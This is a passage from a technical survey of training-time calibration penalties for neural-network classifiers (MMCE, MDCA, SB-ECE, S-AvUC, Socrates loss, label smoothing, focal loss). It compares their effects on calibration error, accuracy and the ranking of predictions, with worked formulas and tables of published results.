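Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replaced the bins with a kernel, a function that measures how close two confidences are. Let rᵢ be the confidence of prediction i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a batch of m examples, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) is given by

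MMCE² = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ)

k(rᵢ, rⱼ) = exp(−|rᵢ − rⱼ|/0.4)

The kernel is 1 for equal confidences and 0.37 for confidences 0.4 apart. The error cᵢ − rᵢ is positive for a right prediction and negative for a wrong one, so their errors offset each other if the confidences are similar. When every prediction in the batch has the same confidence r, the formula reduces to |accuracy − r|. At an accuracy of 0.95, the penalty therefore raises a confidence of 0.90 and lowers one of 0.99.

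Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, MMCE is zero only for a calibrated model. During training, they treated each cᵢ as a constant and computed gradients only through the confidences. Batches of about 100 examples were large enough, and comparing all pairs lengthened training by at most 10%.

Because networks make fewer mistakes on training data than on test data, they also tried a weighted version, which gives the right and the wrong predictions in a batch equal total weight. This changes what the penalty measures. If all predictions have the same confidence r, the weighted version equals |1 − 2r| as long as the batch contains at least one mistake. It is then lowest at a confidence of 0.5, whatever the accuracy. The proof doesn't cover this version, but it gave lower ECE in most of their experiments:

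| Data | Ordinary loss | MMCE, unweighted | MMCE, weighted | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 15.0% | 10.4% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 16.5% | 15.8% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Phone motion sensors | 7.6% | 5.5% | 5.9% | 2.7% |

The weighted version probably works partly as focal loss does, with a downward bias that offsets overfitting.

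The confidence penalty did better than MMCE on two of the five datasets, but MMCE kept justified high confidence on many more images. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 89% of test images a confidence above 0.99, and 97.7% of those predictions were right. MMCE gave 72% of images a confidence that high, and 99.7% of those predictions were right. The confidence penalty did so for only 7% of images, and 97.0% of those predictions were right.

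### MDCA: matching class averages

Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, avoided both bins and correctness. Their penalty, the multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy (MDCA), compares two averages for each class:

MDCA = (1/K) Σₖ |p̄ₖ − q̄ₖ|

Here p̄ₖ is the average probability that the network gives to class k in the batch, and q̄ₖ is the fraction of the batch labeled k. The following batch has four photographs.

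| Label | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Fox | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **Average probability** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Share of labels** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Difference** | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

MDCA is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15)/3 = 0.10. To reduce it, the network has to give less probability to cat and dog and more to fox. Making this change in any of the four photographs reduces MDCA equally, although only one shows a fox.

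Opposite errors in a batch can cancel completely in MDCA. Suppose the batch has two cats, each given probability 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat, and two dogs with the reverse. All four predictions are wrong at a confidence of 0.9, but the average probability for each class is 0.5, which matches the labels, so MDCA is zero. Correcting these predictions is left to cross-entropy, which is 2.30 for each one.

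Cross-entropy also controls the class averages over the whole training set. Most networks add a learned constant, the bias, to each logit. The derivative of the average cross-entropy with respect to the bias for class k is exactly p̄ₖ − q̄ₖ, so these differences are all zero at the minimum. MDCA can therefore change that minimum only because it acts on each batch separately. Focal loss doesn't match the averages in this way, so MDCA has a larger mismatch to correct when combined with it.

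Hebbalaguppe and colleagues added MDCA to three losses and got these ECE values:

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | with MDCA | Label smoothing | with MDCA | Focal loss | with MDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 9.3% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet-56 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
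| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional | 14.8% | 16.5% | 3.5% | 17.3% | 13.4% | 16.6% |

MDCA hardly reduced the large calibration errors of the cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and it made calibration worse with every loss on 20 Newsgroups. But it can raise confidence when a network is underconfident. On SVHN, label smoothing made a smaller ResNet-20 underconfident, and adding MDCA lowered its ECE from 8.9% to 6.5%, still far above the 1.6% of plain cross-entropy.

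The same experiments included MMCE, which lowered ECE in six of nine settings and raised it in three. A 2026 paper from some of the same researchers, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues), tested MMCE and MDCA again with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. ECE was 6.0% with cross-entropy, 8.7% with MMCE and 5.7% with focal loss plus MDCA. On a version of the dataset with some classes much rarer than others, the values were 21.7%, 25.9% and 11.3%. The early gains from MMCE thus depend on the network and the training recipe. A 2026 benchmark by Horowitz and Gal, covered in the comparison with recalibration, includes both methods.

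### Soft bins and soft uncertainty

Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), kept the bins but let each prediction belong partly to several of them. If bin j has its centre at ξⱼ, the share of a prediction with confidence r that belongs to it is

uⱼ(r) = exp(−(r − ξⱼ)²/τ) / Σₗ exp(−(r − ξₗ)²/τ)

A small τ assigns each prediction almost entirely to one bin, and a larger τ spreads it more widely across bins. The soft-binned ECE (SB-ECE) weights each prediction by its share in a bin when computing that bin's size, average confidence and accuracy, then applies the usual ECE formula.

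Suppose the two bins in the earlier example have centres at 0.625 and 0.875, and τ = 0.01. When the wrong prediction moves from 0.76 to 0.74, its share in the upper bin falls from 62% to 38%, rather than from 100% to zero. The SB-ECE changes from 0.25 to 0.24, whereas the ordinary ECE dropped from 0.51 to 0.24.

In SB-ECE, correctness is still 0 or 1. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) makes correctness differentiable too, in a variant called DECE. According to Lane, DECE follows ordinary ECE more closely than SB-ECE does, and training with it produces better-calibrated models.

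The second objective of Karandikar and colleagues, soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration (S-AvUC), favours low entropy for right predictions and high entropy for wrong ones. An earlier version sorted predictions into four groups with a fixed entropy threshold. S-AvUC replaces the threshold with a smooth score s between 0 and 1:

s = σ((1/τ) ln[h(1 − κ)/((1 − h)κ)])

where h is the entropy divided by its maximum, ln K, and σ is the logistic function. The score is 0.5 when h equals the threshold κ. The loss is

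S-AvUC = ln(1 + (n_AU + n_IC)/(n_AC + n_IU))

In the subscripts, A and I stand for accurate and inaccurate, and C and U stand for certain and uncertain. An accurate prediction adds s·tanh(H) to n_AU and (1 − s)(1 − tanh(H)) to n_AC, and an inaccurate one adds the same amounts to n_IU and n_IC.

Their results are averages over ten training runs. Their ECE squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy and uses bins with equal numbers of examples, so the values are not comparable with those in other tables.

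| Training loss | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.6% | 95.5% | 9.1% | 78.7% |
| Cross-entropy with MMCE | 1.6% | 95.0% | 4.8% | 77.2% |
| Focal loss | 5.5% | 95.0% | 4.7% | 78.3% |
| Focal loss with SB-ECE | 1.2% | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.6% |
| Focal loss with S-AvUC | 1.6% | 94.4% | 1.6% | 78.1% |

The focal-loss network on CIFAR-100 was underconfident, and both soft objectives moved its reliability curve close to the diagonal. This is good evidence that a direct penalty can correct underconfidence.

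These penalties have settings to choose besides λ. *ESD* (2023) lists the kernel width for MMCE, the number of bins and their softness for SB-ECE, and the entropy threshold and its softness for S-AvUC.

### Where each penalty is lowest

The case of 100 identical inputs from the section on focal loss shows which of these penalties measure calibration. A two-class network has to give all the inputs the same confidence, and 80 of its predictions are right. If all 100 are in one batch, each penalty on its own is lowest at the following confidence:

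| Penalty | Best confidence |
|---|---|
| MMCE, unweighted | 0.80 |
| MMCE, weighted | 0.50 |
| MDCA | 0.80 |
| SB-ECE | 0.80 |
| S-AvUC | 1.00 |

S-AvUC rewards certainty on right predictions and penalises it on wrong ones. If a network can't separate the 80 right predictions from the 20 wrong ones, making all 100 more certain lowers the loss overall. This upward bias in confidence may be one reason S-AvUC worked well with focal loss, which biases confidence downward.

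### Noise in small batches

Cross-entropy is an average over examples, so the gradient from a random batch is correct on average. MDCA lacks this property because it uses absolute values. Suppose there are two classes and every input has a 0.7 chance of belonging to the first. Over the whole dataset, MDCA is lowest at a prediction of 0.7. With batches of one, it becomes the absolute error, whose expected value is lowest at a prediction of 1. The minimum is at 0.75 with batches of four and at 0.70 with batches of 100. Very small batches therefore push a network towards overconfidence in this example.

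*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) addresses the same kind of bias in a penalty for data whose distribution differs between training and use. Computing the original formula on a batch gives a biased gradient, so the paper derives an equivalent formula and proves it is suitable for training on batches.

Larger batches reduce the noise but can worsen calibration. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues got the best calibration from MDCA with batches of 64 or 128. They attribute the decline at larger sizes to poorer generalisation, which also affected networks trained with focal loss alone.

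### Training data without mistakes

Overfitting is a more serious problem for these penalties. If a network classifies every training example correctly, all five penalties in the table above are lowest at a confidence of 1, so they push confidence up, as cross-entropy does. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE can't prevent overfitting in this situation.

Networks trained with cross-entropy are often well calibrated on their training data but not on new data, so a penalty computed on the training data has almost nothing to correct. When Karandikar and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, the ordinary ECE was 0.05% on training data and 2.7% on test data for CIFAR-10, and 0.45% and 6.9% for CIFAR-100. With focal loss, the ECE on the CIFAR-100 training data was 9.2%, so the penalty had an error to reduce. But removing all of that underconfidence would leave nothing to offset the effect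 of overfitting on new data, so the penalty weight λ still needs tuning.

For the two cross-entropy cases, the training set was split into a larger and a smaller part. Each pass over the data first minimised cross-entropy on the larger part, then the calibration penalty on the smaller part. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the paper's squared version of test ECE from 9.1% to 6.1% with S-AvUC and 6.9% with SB-ECE. On CIFAR-10, the error rose slightly with both penalties.

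### Bilevel training on held-out data

Sanguin and colleagues use held-out data through bilevel optimisation, in which one minimisation problem contains another. The inner problem trains the network on a weighted cross-entropy, with a separate weight wᵢ for each training example. The outer problem chooses these weights to minimise the average of

−[c ln r + (1 − c) ln(1 − r)]

over a validation set, where r is again the confidence and c is the correctness. This is the cross-entropy between confidence and correctness, a proper loss that needs no bins.

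The algorithm first trains the network for a fixed number of ordinary steps using the current example weights. It then differentiates back through those steps to find how each example's weight affected the validation loss, adjusts the weights and repeats. An example that makes the network overconfident on validation data can therefore lose weight, even if the network already classifies all the training data correctly.

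The method loses some of the convenience of self-calibration because it needs labelled validation data throughout training, just as temperature scaling needs held-out data afterwards. Since the weights adapt to the validation set, an unbiased measurement of calibration requires another separate set. Sanguin and colleagues say that computing the outer gradient usually takes a lot of time and memory. In their experiments, the method reduced calibration error without losing accuracy, but they tested it only on small artificial datasets and simulated blood-alcohol data.

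*Meta-Calibration* has a similar structure but adjusts the label smoothing instead of the example weights, with DECE as the outer objective.

### Generative cross-entropy and Socrates loss

*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) builds the comparison with the batch into the main loss. It divides the probability of the labelled class by the average probability that the network gives to that class across the batch:

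L = −ln(p_y / p̄_y)

If the network doubles its probability for "cat" on every image, the ratio for cat photographs stays the same, so indiscriminate confidence no longer lowers their loss. The paper proves that the loss is strictly proper. In tests on small training sets, it had the lowest ECE in every case except CIFAR-10 with 5,000 examples, where focal loss had a slightly lower ECE but was more than a point less accurate. The loss still favours a confidence of 1 on a training set the network has memorised.

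Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, took a different approach and added an "unknown" class to the network's outputs. No training example has this label. For an example with labelled class y, the loss is

L = −(1 − p_y)^γ [t ln p_y + b(1 − t) ln p_u]

where p_u is the probability of the unknown class. The factor in front comes from focal loss. The number b is the highest probability outside the labelled class minus p_u, so it is zero when "unknown" is the strongest alternative. The target t starts at 1 and follows the network's past predictions for the example. After each pass over the data, it becomes αt + (1 − α)p_y.

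In one of their examples, the labelled class has probability 0.5, a wrong class 0.3 and "unknown" 0.2. With t = 0.5 and γ = 2, the loss is 0.107. If the wrong class and "unknown" swap probabilities, b becomes zero and the loss falls to 0.087. Moving probability from a wrong class to "unknown" therefore reduces the loss. Unlike MMCE or MDCA, this loss does not compare confidence with accuracy over a group of predictions.

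Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report these ECE values, averaged over five runs:

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | Focal loss | Socrates loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 7.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13.2% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
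| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 10.2% | 2.9% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 16.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 4.1% |

Socrates loss had a clearly lower ECE than cross-entropy in five of the six settings, and its accuracy was within one point of cross-entropy's in all six. Temperature scaling of the cross-entropy network did about as well or better in every setting except Food-101. *Meta-Calibration* did poorly in the same tests, with an ECE of 13.5% for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and an average accuracy of 35% on SVHN.

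It is unclear how much the unknown class contributes. For the vision transformer, the chosen α was 1, which keeps t at 1 and removes the unknown term, leaving focal loss with an unused extra output. For Food-101 and the other two CIFAR-100 networks, α was 0.999. At that value, 1 − t can't exceed 0.26 even after 300 passes over the data, so the unknown term has little weight for most of training.

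## Accuracy, penalty strength and the ranking of predictions

The penalties affect a model's accuracy as well as its calibration, and they also affect how well its confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. The size of these effects on accuracy and separation depends largely on the penalty strength.

### Why accuracy can rise, stay the same or fall

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the penalties would not change accuracy. The best prediction under label smoothing, (1 − ε)η + ε/K, ranks the classes in the same order as the true probabilities η, so the predicted class stays the same. The confidence penalty and focal loss also give the most likely class the highest probability. Any change in accuracy therefore comes from the limits of real training, such as finite data and training steps.

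Accuracy rises when the penalty reduces overfitting, for example by weakening the pressure to enlarge logit gaps on mislabelled and atypical images. Zhou and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet and again on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing raised average accuracy in all eight cases, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points.

They also split the smoothing term in two and trained a small vision transformer with each part. The first part shrinks the gaps between the labelled class's logit and the logits below it, and it raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.2% to 76.0%. The second part widens the gaps between the labelled class's logit and any logits above it, which exist only when the network misclassifies the example. On its own, this part lowered accuracy to 73.6%.

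Rare classes can lose accuracy even when overall accuracy improves. Zhou and colleagues added label smoothing to focal loss on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has 100 times as many training images as its rarest. Overall test accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.4%, and accuracy on the frequent classes rose from 71.6% to 80.8%, but accuracy on the rarer classes fell from 87.2% to 59.0%. These figures fit a split into eight frequent classes and two rarer ones, so the frequent classes make up most of the average. The network trained with focal loss alone was unusually accurate on the rarer classes, and smoothing may have partly undone a bias in their favour.

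Smoothing can also lower accuracy when engineers reuse a network for another task. In one test, researchers froze the hidden layers of a network trained on ImageNet and trained a new final layer to classify CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.4% when the ImageNet training was ordinary and 74.6% when it used label smoothing, although smoothing had improved accuracy on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the tight clusters that smoothing produces, which also lack the detail that distillation uses.

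Strong focal loss probably lowers accuracy in a different way, by giving very little weight to examples that the network has only just learned. If the labelled class has probability 0.7, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to its logit has magnitude 0.30. For focal loss with γ = 5, the magnitude is 0.0038, about 80 times smaller. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step and can outweigh such a small gradient. The example then stays close to the boundary between classes, and similar new inputs may be misclassified.

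### The comparison of 2021

The best-known measurements of this trade-off are from *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), in which Wang, Feng and Zhang compared cross-entropy with three penalised losses: label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute logits to cross-entropy. The researchers trained a ResNet-32 on three image collections and an eight-layer convolutional network on newsgroup posts. Each table cell gives ECE and then accuracy, averaged over five runs.

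| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0% / 95.0% | 1.8% / 95.2% | 1.9% / 95.3% | 1.0% / 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% / 90.5% | 2.7% / 90.1% | 2.9% / 90.1% | 3.0% / 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5% / 64.6% | 2.3% / 63.7% | 8.1% / 63.1% | 2.3% / 60.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8% / 72.9% | 5.9% / 72.8% | 13.3% / 73.6% | 3.8% / 59.2% |

Every penalty lowered ECE on every dataset. Label smoothing lowered accuracy by less than one point, while focal loss lowered it by four points on CIFAR-100 and almost fourteen on 20 Newsgroups. On CIFAR-100, the two methods had nearly the same ECE, but label smoothing classified 3.4% more of the images correctly.

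The way Wang and colleagues chose penalty strengths weakens their comparison. They tried five values for most methods and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the test data. An engineer would have to choose without seeing the test labels, so the penalised losses look better calibrated here than they would in practice. Cross-entropy had no penalty strength to tune. Wang and colleagues also ignored accuracy when choosing, and they selected γ = 5 for focal loss on both CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups.

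### Newer accuracy figures

Horowitz and Gal selected by validation NLL instead of ECE. They considered ε = 0.05 and 0.1 for label smoothing, and γ = 2 and 3 for focal loss, along with versions of focal loss that vary γ between examples. Of the last six datasets, three are tables of measurements and three are text collections. Most of the accuracies are averages over four runs.

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
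|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.1% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 76.8% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| Helena (table) | 37.6% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Jannis (table) | 70.5% | 70.8% | 69.6% |
| Covertype (table) | 90.4% | 90.6% | 89.2% |
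| 20 Newsgroups | 76.9% | 83.2% | 79.5% |
| Amazon reviews, five classes | 68.6% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Amazon reviews, two classes | 91.7% | 91.8% | 91.6% |

Label smoothing had the higher average accuracy in ten of the eleven settings, though often by less than the variation between runs. Focal loss was more accurate than cross-entropy in five settings and less accurate in six, with the largest drop on Tiny-ImageNet. On 20 Newsgroups it was 2.6 points more accurate, whereas in the 2021 comparison it was almost fourteen points less accurate. The two studies used different networks, but the milder γ and the better selection rule are likely reasons for the reversal. Focal loss therefore does not always reduce accuracy as much as it did in 2021, and that result is a warning about choosing the strength by ECE alone.

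Hebbalaguppe and colleagues (2026) found that combining focal loss with MDCA gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy in all five settings they tested, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Results for AdaFocal, which adjusts γ during training, varied far more. It lost 10.6 points on a version of ImageNet with many rare classes but gained 4.6 points with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

### Choosing the strength

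The best strength varies by dataset. In the 2021 comparison, the ε with the lowest ECE was 0.01 on SVHN, 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups. Because 0.09 was the largest value tried, a larger ε might have done better on those last two datasets. For focal loss, the best γ was 1 on SVHN, 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups. Wang and colleagues found that a small change in strength could raise ECE considerably. The L1 penalty worked best at 0.05 on CIFAR-10 but failed outright at that strength and above on CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups.

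The harder datasets needed stronger penalties because cross-entropy left the network more overconfident on them. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained on between 3,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and searched for the best penalty strength at each training-set size. For the penalties they tested, the best strength fell as the training set grew and accuracy improved. A strength that is right at one level of accuracy is therefore too strong at a higher one, which is a problem for a model whose accuracy changes as it learns from a stream of data.

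The formula for the smoothed target doesn't give the right ε either. On CIFAR-100, ε = 0.09 sets a target confidence of 0.911 for the training images. But average confidence on the test images must have been within 2.3 points of the 63.7% accuracy, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Most of the fall in confidence, from 0.911 to around 0.64, happened because the network was less confident on images it had not seen. The size of that fall depends on the data and the network, and can only be measured on new data.

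The best smoothing strength also depends on how success is measured. In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), a study of classifying sentences by difficulty in several languages, ε = 0.1 worked best and values of 0.15 or more made predictions worse. Meister and colleagues got their best translations with much larger values, while 0.1 was already too strong for calibration in Liu and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet tests. The common default of 0.1 is therefore only a starting point for a search.

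### What temperature scaling can still recover

A penalised network may be better calibrated than an unpenalised one when training ends, but worse calibrated after both are recalibrated. Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of their networks on held-out data and measured ECE again.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.72% (T = 1.82) | 1.35% (T = 1.11) | 1.22% (T = 1.12) | 0.80% (T = 1.10) |
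| CIFAR-10 | 0.95% (T = 2.51) | 2.54% (T = 0.96) | 2.71% (T = 0.95) | 1.39% (T = 0.76) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.35% (T = 2.19) | 1.37% (T = 1.04) | 3.92% (T = 1.24) | 2.14% (T = 0.97) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 3.11% (T = 4.18) | 5.22% (T = 1.06) | 2.71% (T = 1.48) | 3.77% (T = 0.89) |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling took cross-entropy from the highest ECE to the lowest. It hardly helped label smoothing, because the smoothed network's average confidence was already about right, with confidence too high on some inputs and too low on others. The network was still overconfident on the inputs where its confidence was lowest, and a single temperature cannot fix that without also changing its confidence on the other inputs.

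The exceptions were the L1 penalty, which beat cross-entropy on 20 Newsgroups, and label smoothing, which was practically level with it on CIFAR-100. Histogram binning is a recalibration method that sorts held-out predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. With this method, cross-entropy had the lowest average ECE on all four datasets, although it was only slightly ahead of label smoothing on SVHN (0.68% against 0.70%). A deeper network, ResNet-110, gave similar results on the two CIFAR datasets, and cross-entropy kept its advantage when the held-out set was smaller.

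This test was slightly unfair to the penalties, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the strengths that gave the lowest ECE before recalibration. A weaker penalty might have done better after it, but probably would not have beaten cross-entropy by much. Larger values of ε generally gave a worse ECE even when Wang and colleagues used the test data to choose the best temperature for each network. Later tests, including one by Horowitz and Gal, cover more methods and stronger networks.

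### Losing track of which examples are hard

Wang and colleagues attribute these results to a loss of information. Networks usually learn easy examples before hard ones, so the researchers measured each training image's difficulty by the epoch after which the network never misclassified it again. They then compared this measure with the image's largest logit at the end of training.

With cross-entropy, the images' largest logits covered a wide range and partly separated images learned early from those learned late. With label smoothing and the L1 penalty, nearly all of these logits fell in a narrow range, whatever the image's difficulty. A recalibration method receives only the model's outputs, so it can't give an easy and a hard image different confidences if their outputs are the same.

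The timing supports this account. For each pass over the data, they found the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test set. Under label smoothing, this lowest ECE started to rise after about ten passes on SVHN and CIFAR-10. It rose after 100 passes on CIFAR-100 and after 50 on 20 Newsgroups, in both cases when the learning rate was cut tenfold. The rise was larger and came earlier with a larger ε. They conjecture that the network was then fitting the hard examples while smoothing held down its confidence on the easy ones, so its confidence on the two groups converged.

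The evidence is weaker for focal loss, which compressed the logits less than the other two penalties. Its best achievable ECE stayed high throughout at large values of γ but didn't show the same rise. The logit measurements also come from training images, whereas calibration matters on new ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested inverse focal loss, which reverses focal loss's weighting. Before recalibration, it usually made overconfidence worse. After temperature scaling, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But training for more confidence did not consistently improve calibration after recalibration. Cross-entropy did well on SVHN, ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on 20 Newsgroups, and there was no clear trend with histogram binning.

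### Good calibration without good ranking

Many systems use confidence only to decide which predictions to trust. In selective classification, the model abstains on its least confident cases, and a person or another system handles them. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. Risk at a given coverage depends only on the order of the confidences and on which predictions are right.

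Suppose three models each classify 100 inputs and get 80 right.

| Model | Confidences | ECE | Errors when it answers the most confident inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all 100 | 0 | 20% at any coverage, on average |
| B | 0.95 on 60 inputs (57 right), 0.575 on 40 (23 right) | 0 | 5% at 60% coverage |
| C | 0.99 on the 80 right, 0.97 on the 20 wrong | 18.6% | 0% at 80% coverage |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps identify its errors. Model C is badly overconfident, with all its predictions in one bin, yet a confidence threshold of 0.98 removes every mistake. Squaring every confidence would change the calibration of all three models without changing how each model ranks its predictions.

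Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose there are three classes. For one input, the top logit exceeds the second by 0.1 and the third by 12. For another, it exceeds both others by 0.6. The confidences are 0.525 for the first input and 0.477 for the second. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.550 and 0.624, which reverses their order. The predicted classes stay the same, but a classifier that rejects its least confident predictions may reject different inputs.

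### Why label smoothing worsens the ranking

In a 2024 preprint, *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues trained networks from scratch and varied only ε. They used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet and a segmentation network on street scenes. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the networks answered every input. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than those trained with cross-entropy, and a larger ε made them worse still. When the permitted error rate on ImageNet was 1%, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero, because almost every set of its most confident predictions, however small, contained more than 1% errors.

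This result is surprising because the smoothed target keeps inputs in the same order. If the network reached the ideal prediction (1 − ε)η + ε/K on every input, an input with a higher chance of a right answer would still get a higher confidence. But a network fits some inputs better than others, and there the gradient makes a difference. Subtracting the cross-entropy derivative from the smoothed one leaves

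ε(qₖ − 1/K)

where qₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For the top logit, this is positive if the prediction is right and slightly negative if it is wrong. The logits of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, with ε = 0.1, show the result for two possible labels.

| Label | Derivative for the cat logit, cross-entropy | Derivative for the cat logit, smoothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
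| Cat (prediction right) | −0.133 | −0.067 | +0.067 |
| Dog (prediction wrong) | +0.867 | +0.833 | −0.033 |

Training moves a logit against its derivative. Smoothing therefore weakens the upward push on a right prediction, and it also slightly weakens the downward push on a wrong one. Averaged over the possible labels of an input, the difference is

ε(1 − P − 1/K)

where P is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, it is 0.095 if P is 5% and 0.050 if P is 50%. Among predictions that start with the same confidence, smoothing holds down the reliable ones about twice as hard as the doubtful ones. The doubtful ones move up the ranking.

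Xia and colleagues checked this on images held out from training by comparing predictions with equal softmax confidence. In the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions had higher top logits than right ones, whereas in the one trained with cross-entropy, the top logits were about the same for both groups.

They also added 50,889 sketches of the ImageNet classes to 40,000 ordinary photographs, because networks trained on photographs classify sketches poorly. Each network then gave answers only for the 10% of images (9,088) it was most confident about.

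| Training | ResNet-50: wrong answers | of which sketches | Vision transformer: wrong answers | of which sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 168 (1.8%) | 74 | 125 (1.4%) | 35 |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 296 | 260 (2.9%) | 102 |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 549 | 357 (3.9%) | 161 |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 647 | 548 (6.0%) | 294 |

With label smoothing at the usual ε of 0.1, the ResNet-50 made almost three times as many confident mistakes as with cross-entropy, and most of the additional ones were on sketches. In one street scene, both segmentation networks labelled part of a pavement as road. The cross-entropy network had low confidence in that area, but the label-smoothed network ranked it among its most confident predictions.

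The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 with a smaller network, on film reviews and, more weakly, on two tables of customer data. Xia and colleagues suggest networks fit such simple data more evenly. Their explanation also implies the effect should fade once a network gets every training example right, because smoothing then holds down all the top logits equally. Networks rarely reach that point on ImageNet, but many do on small datasets.

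Another experiment found little change in ranking. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compared models' predictions with the distribution of human annotators' answers for each item. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 reduced the KL divergence between predictions and answers from 0.226 to 0.175. But the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' disagreement was between 0.45 and 0.49 at every smoothing strength, compared with 0.49 for ordinary labels. Every smoothed target has the same entropy, so smoothing gives the network no information about which items are ambiguous.

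### Normalising the logits

The damage is partly reversible, because the top logit still contains information that the softmax discards. Cattelan and Silva had proposed in 2024 to rank predictions by a normalised top logit in place of the softmax confidence:

score = z_max / (Σₖ |zₖ|^p)^(1/p)

They first subtract the mean logit from each logit. The power p comes from a search on labelled held-out data, and Xia and colleagues tried the whole numbers from 1 to 8.

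Suppose one input has two large logits, 3 and 1, and another has 6 and 4. Ignoring the other, smaller logits, the softmax gives both inputs a confidence of 0.881, because it depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is 2 in both cases. With p = 2, their scores are 3/√10 = 0.95 and 6/√52 = 0.83, so the input with the larger top logit ranks lower. In a network trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions tend to have larger top logits than right ones of equal confidence, so the score ranks them lower.

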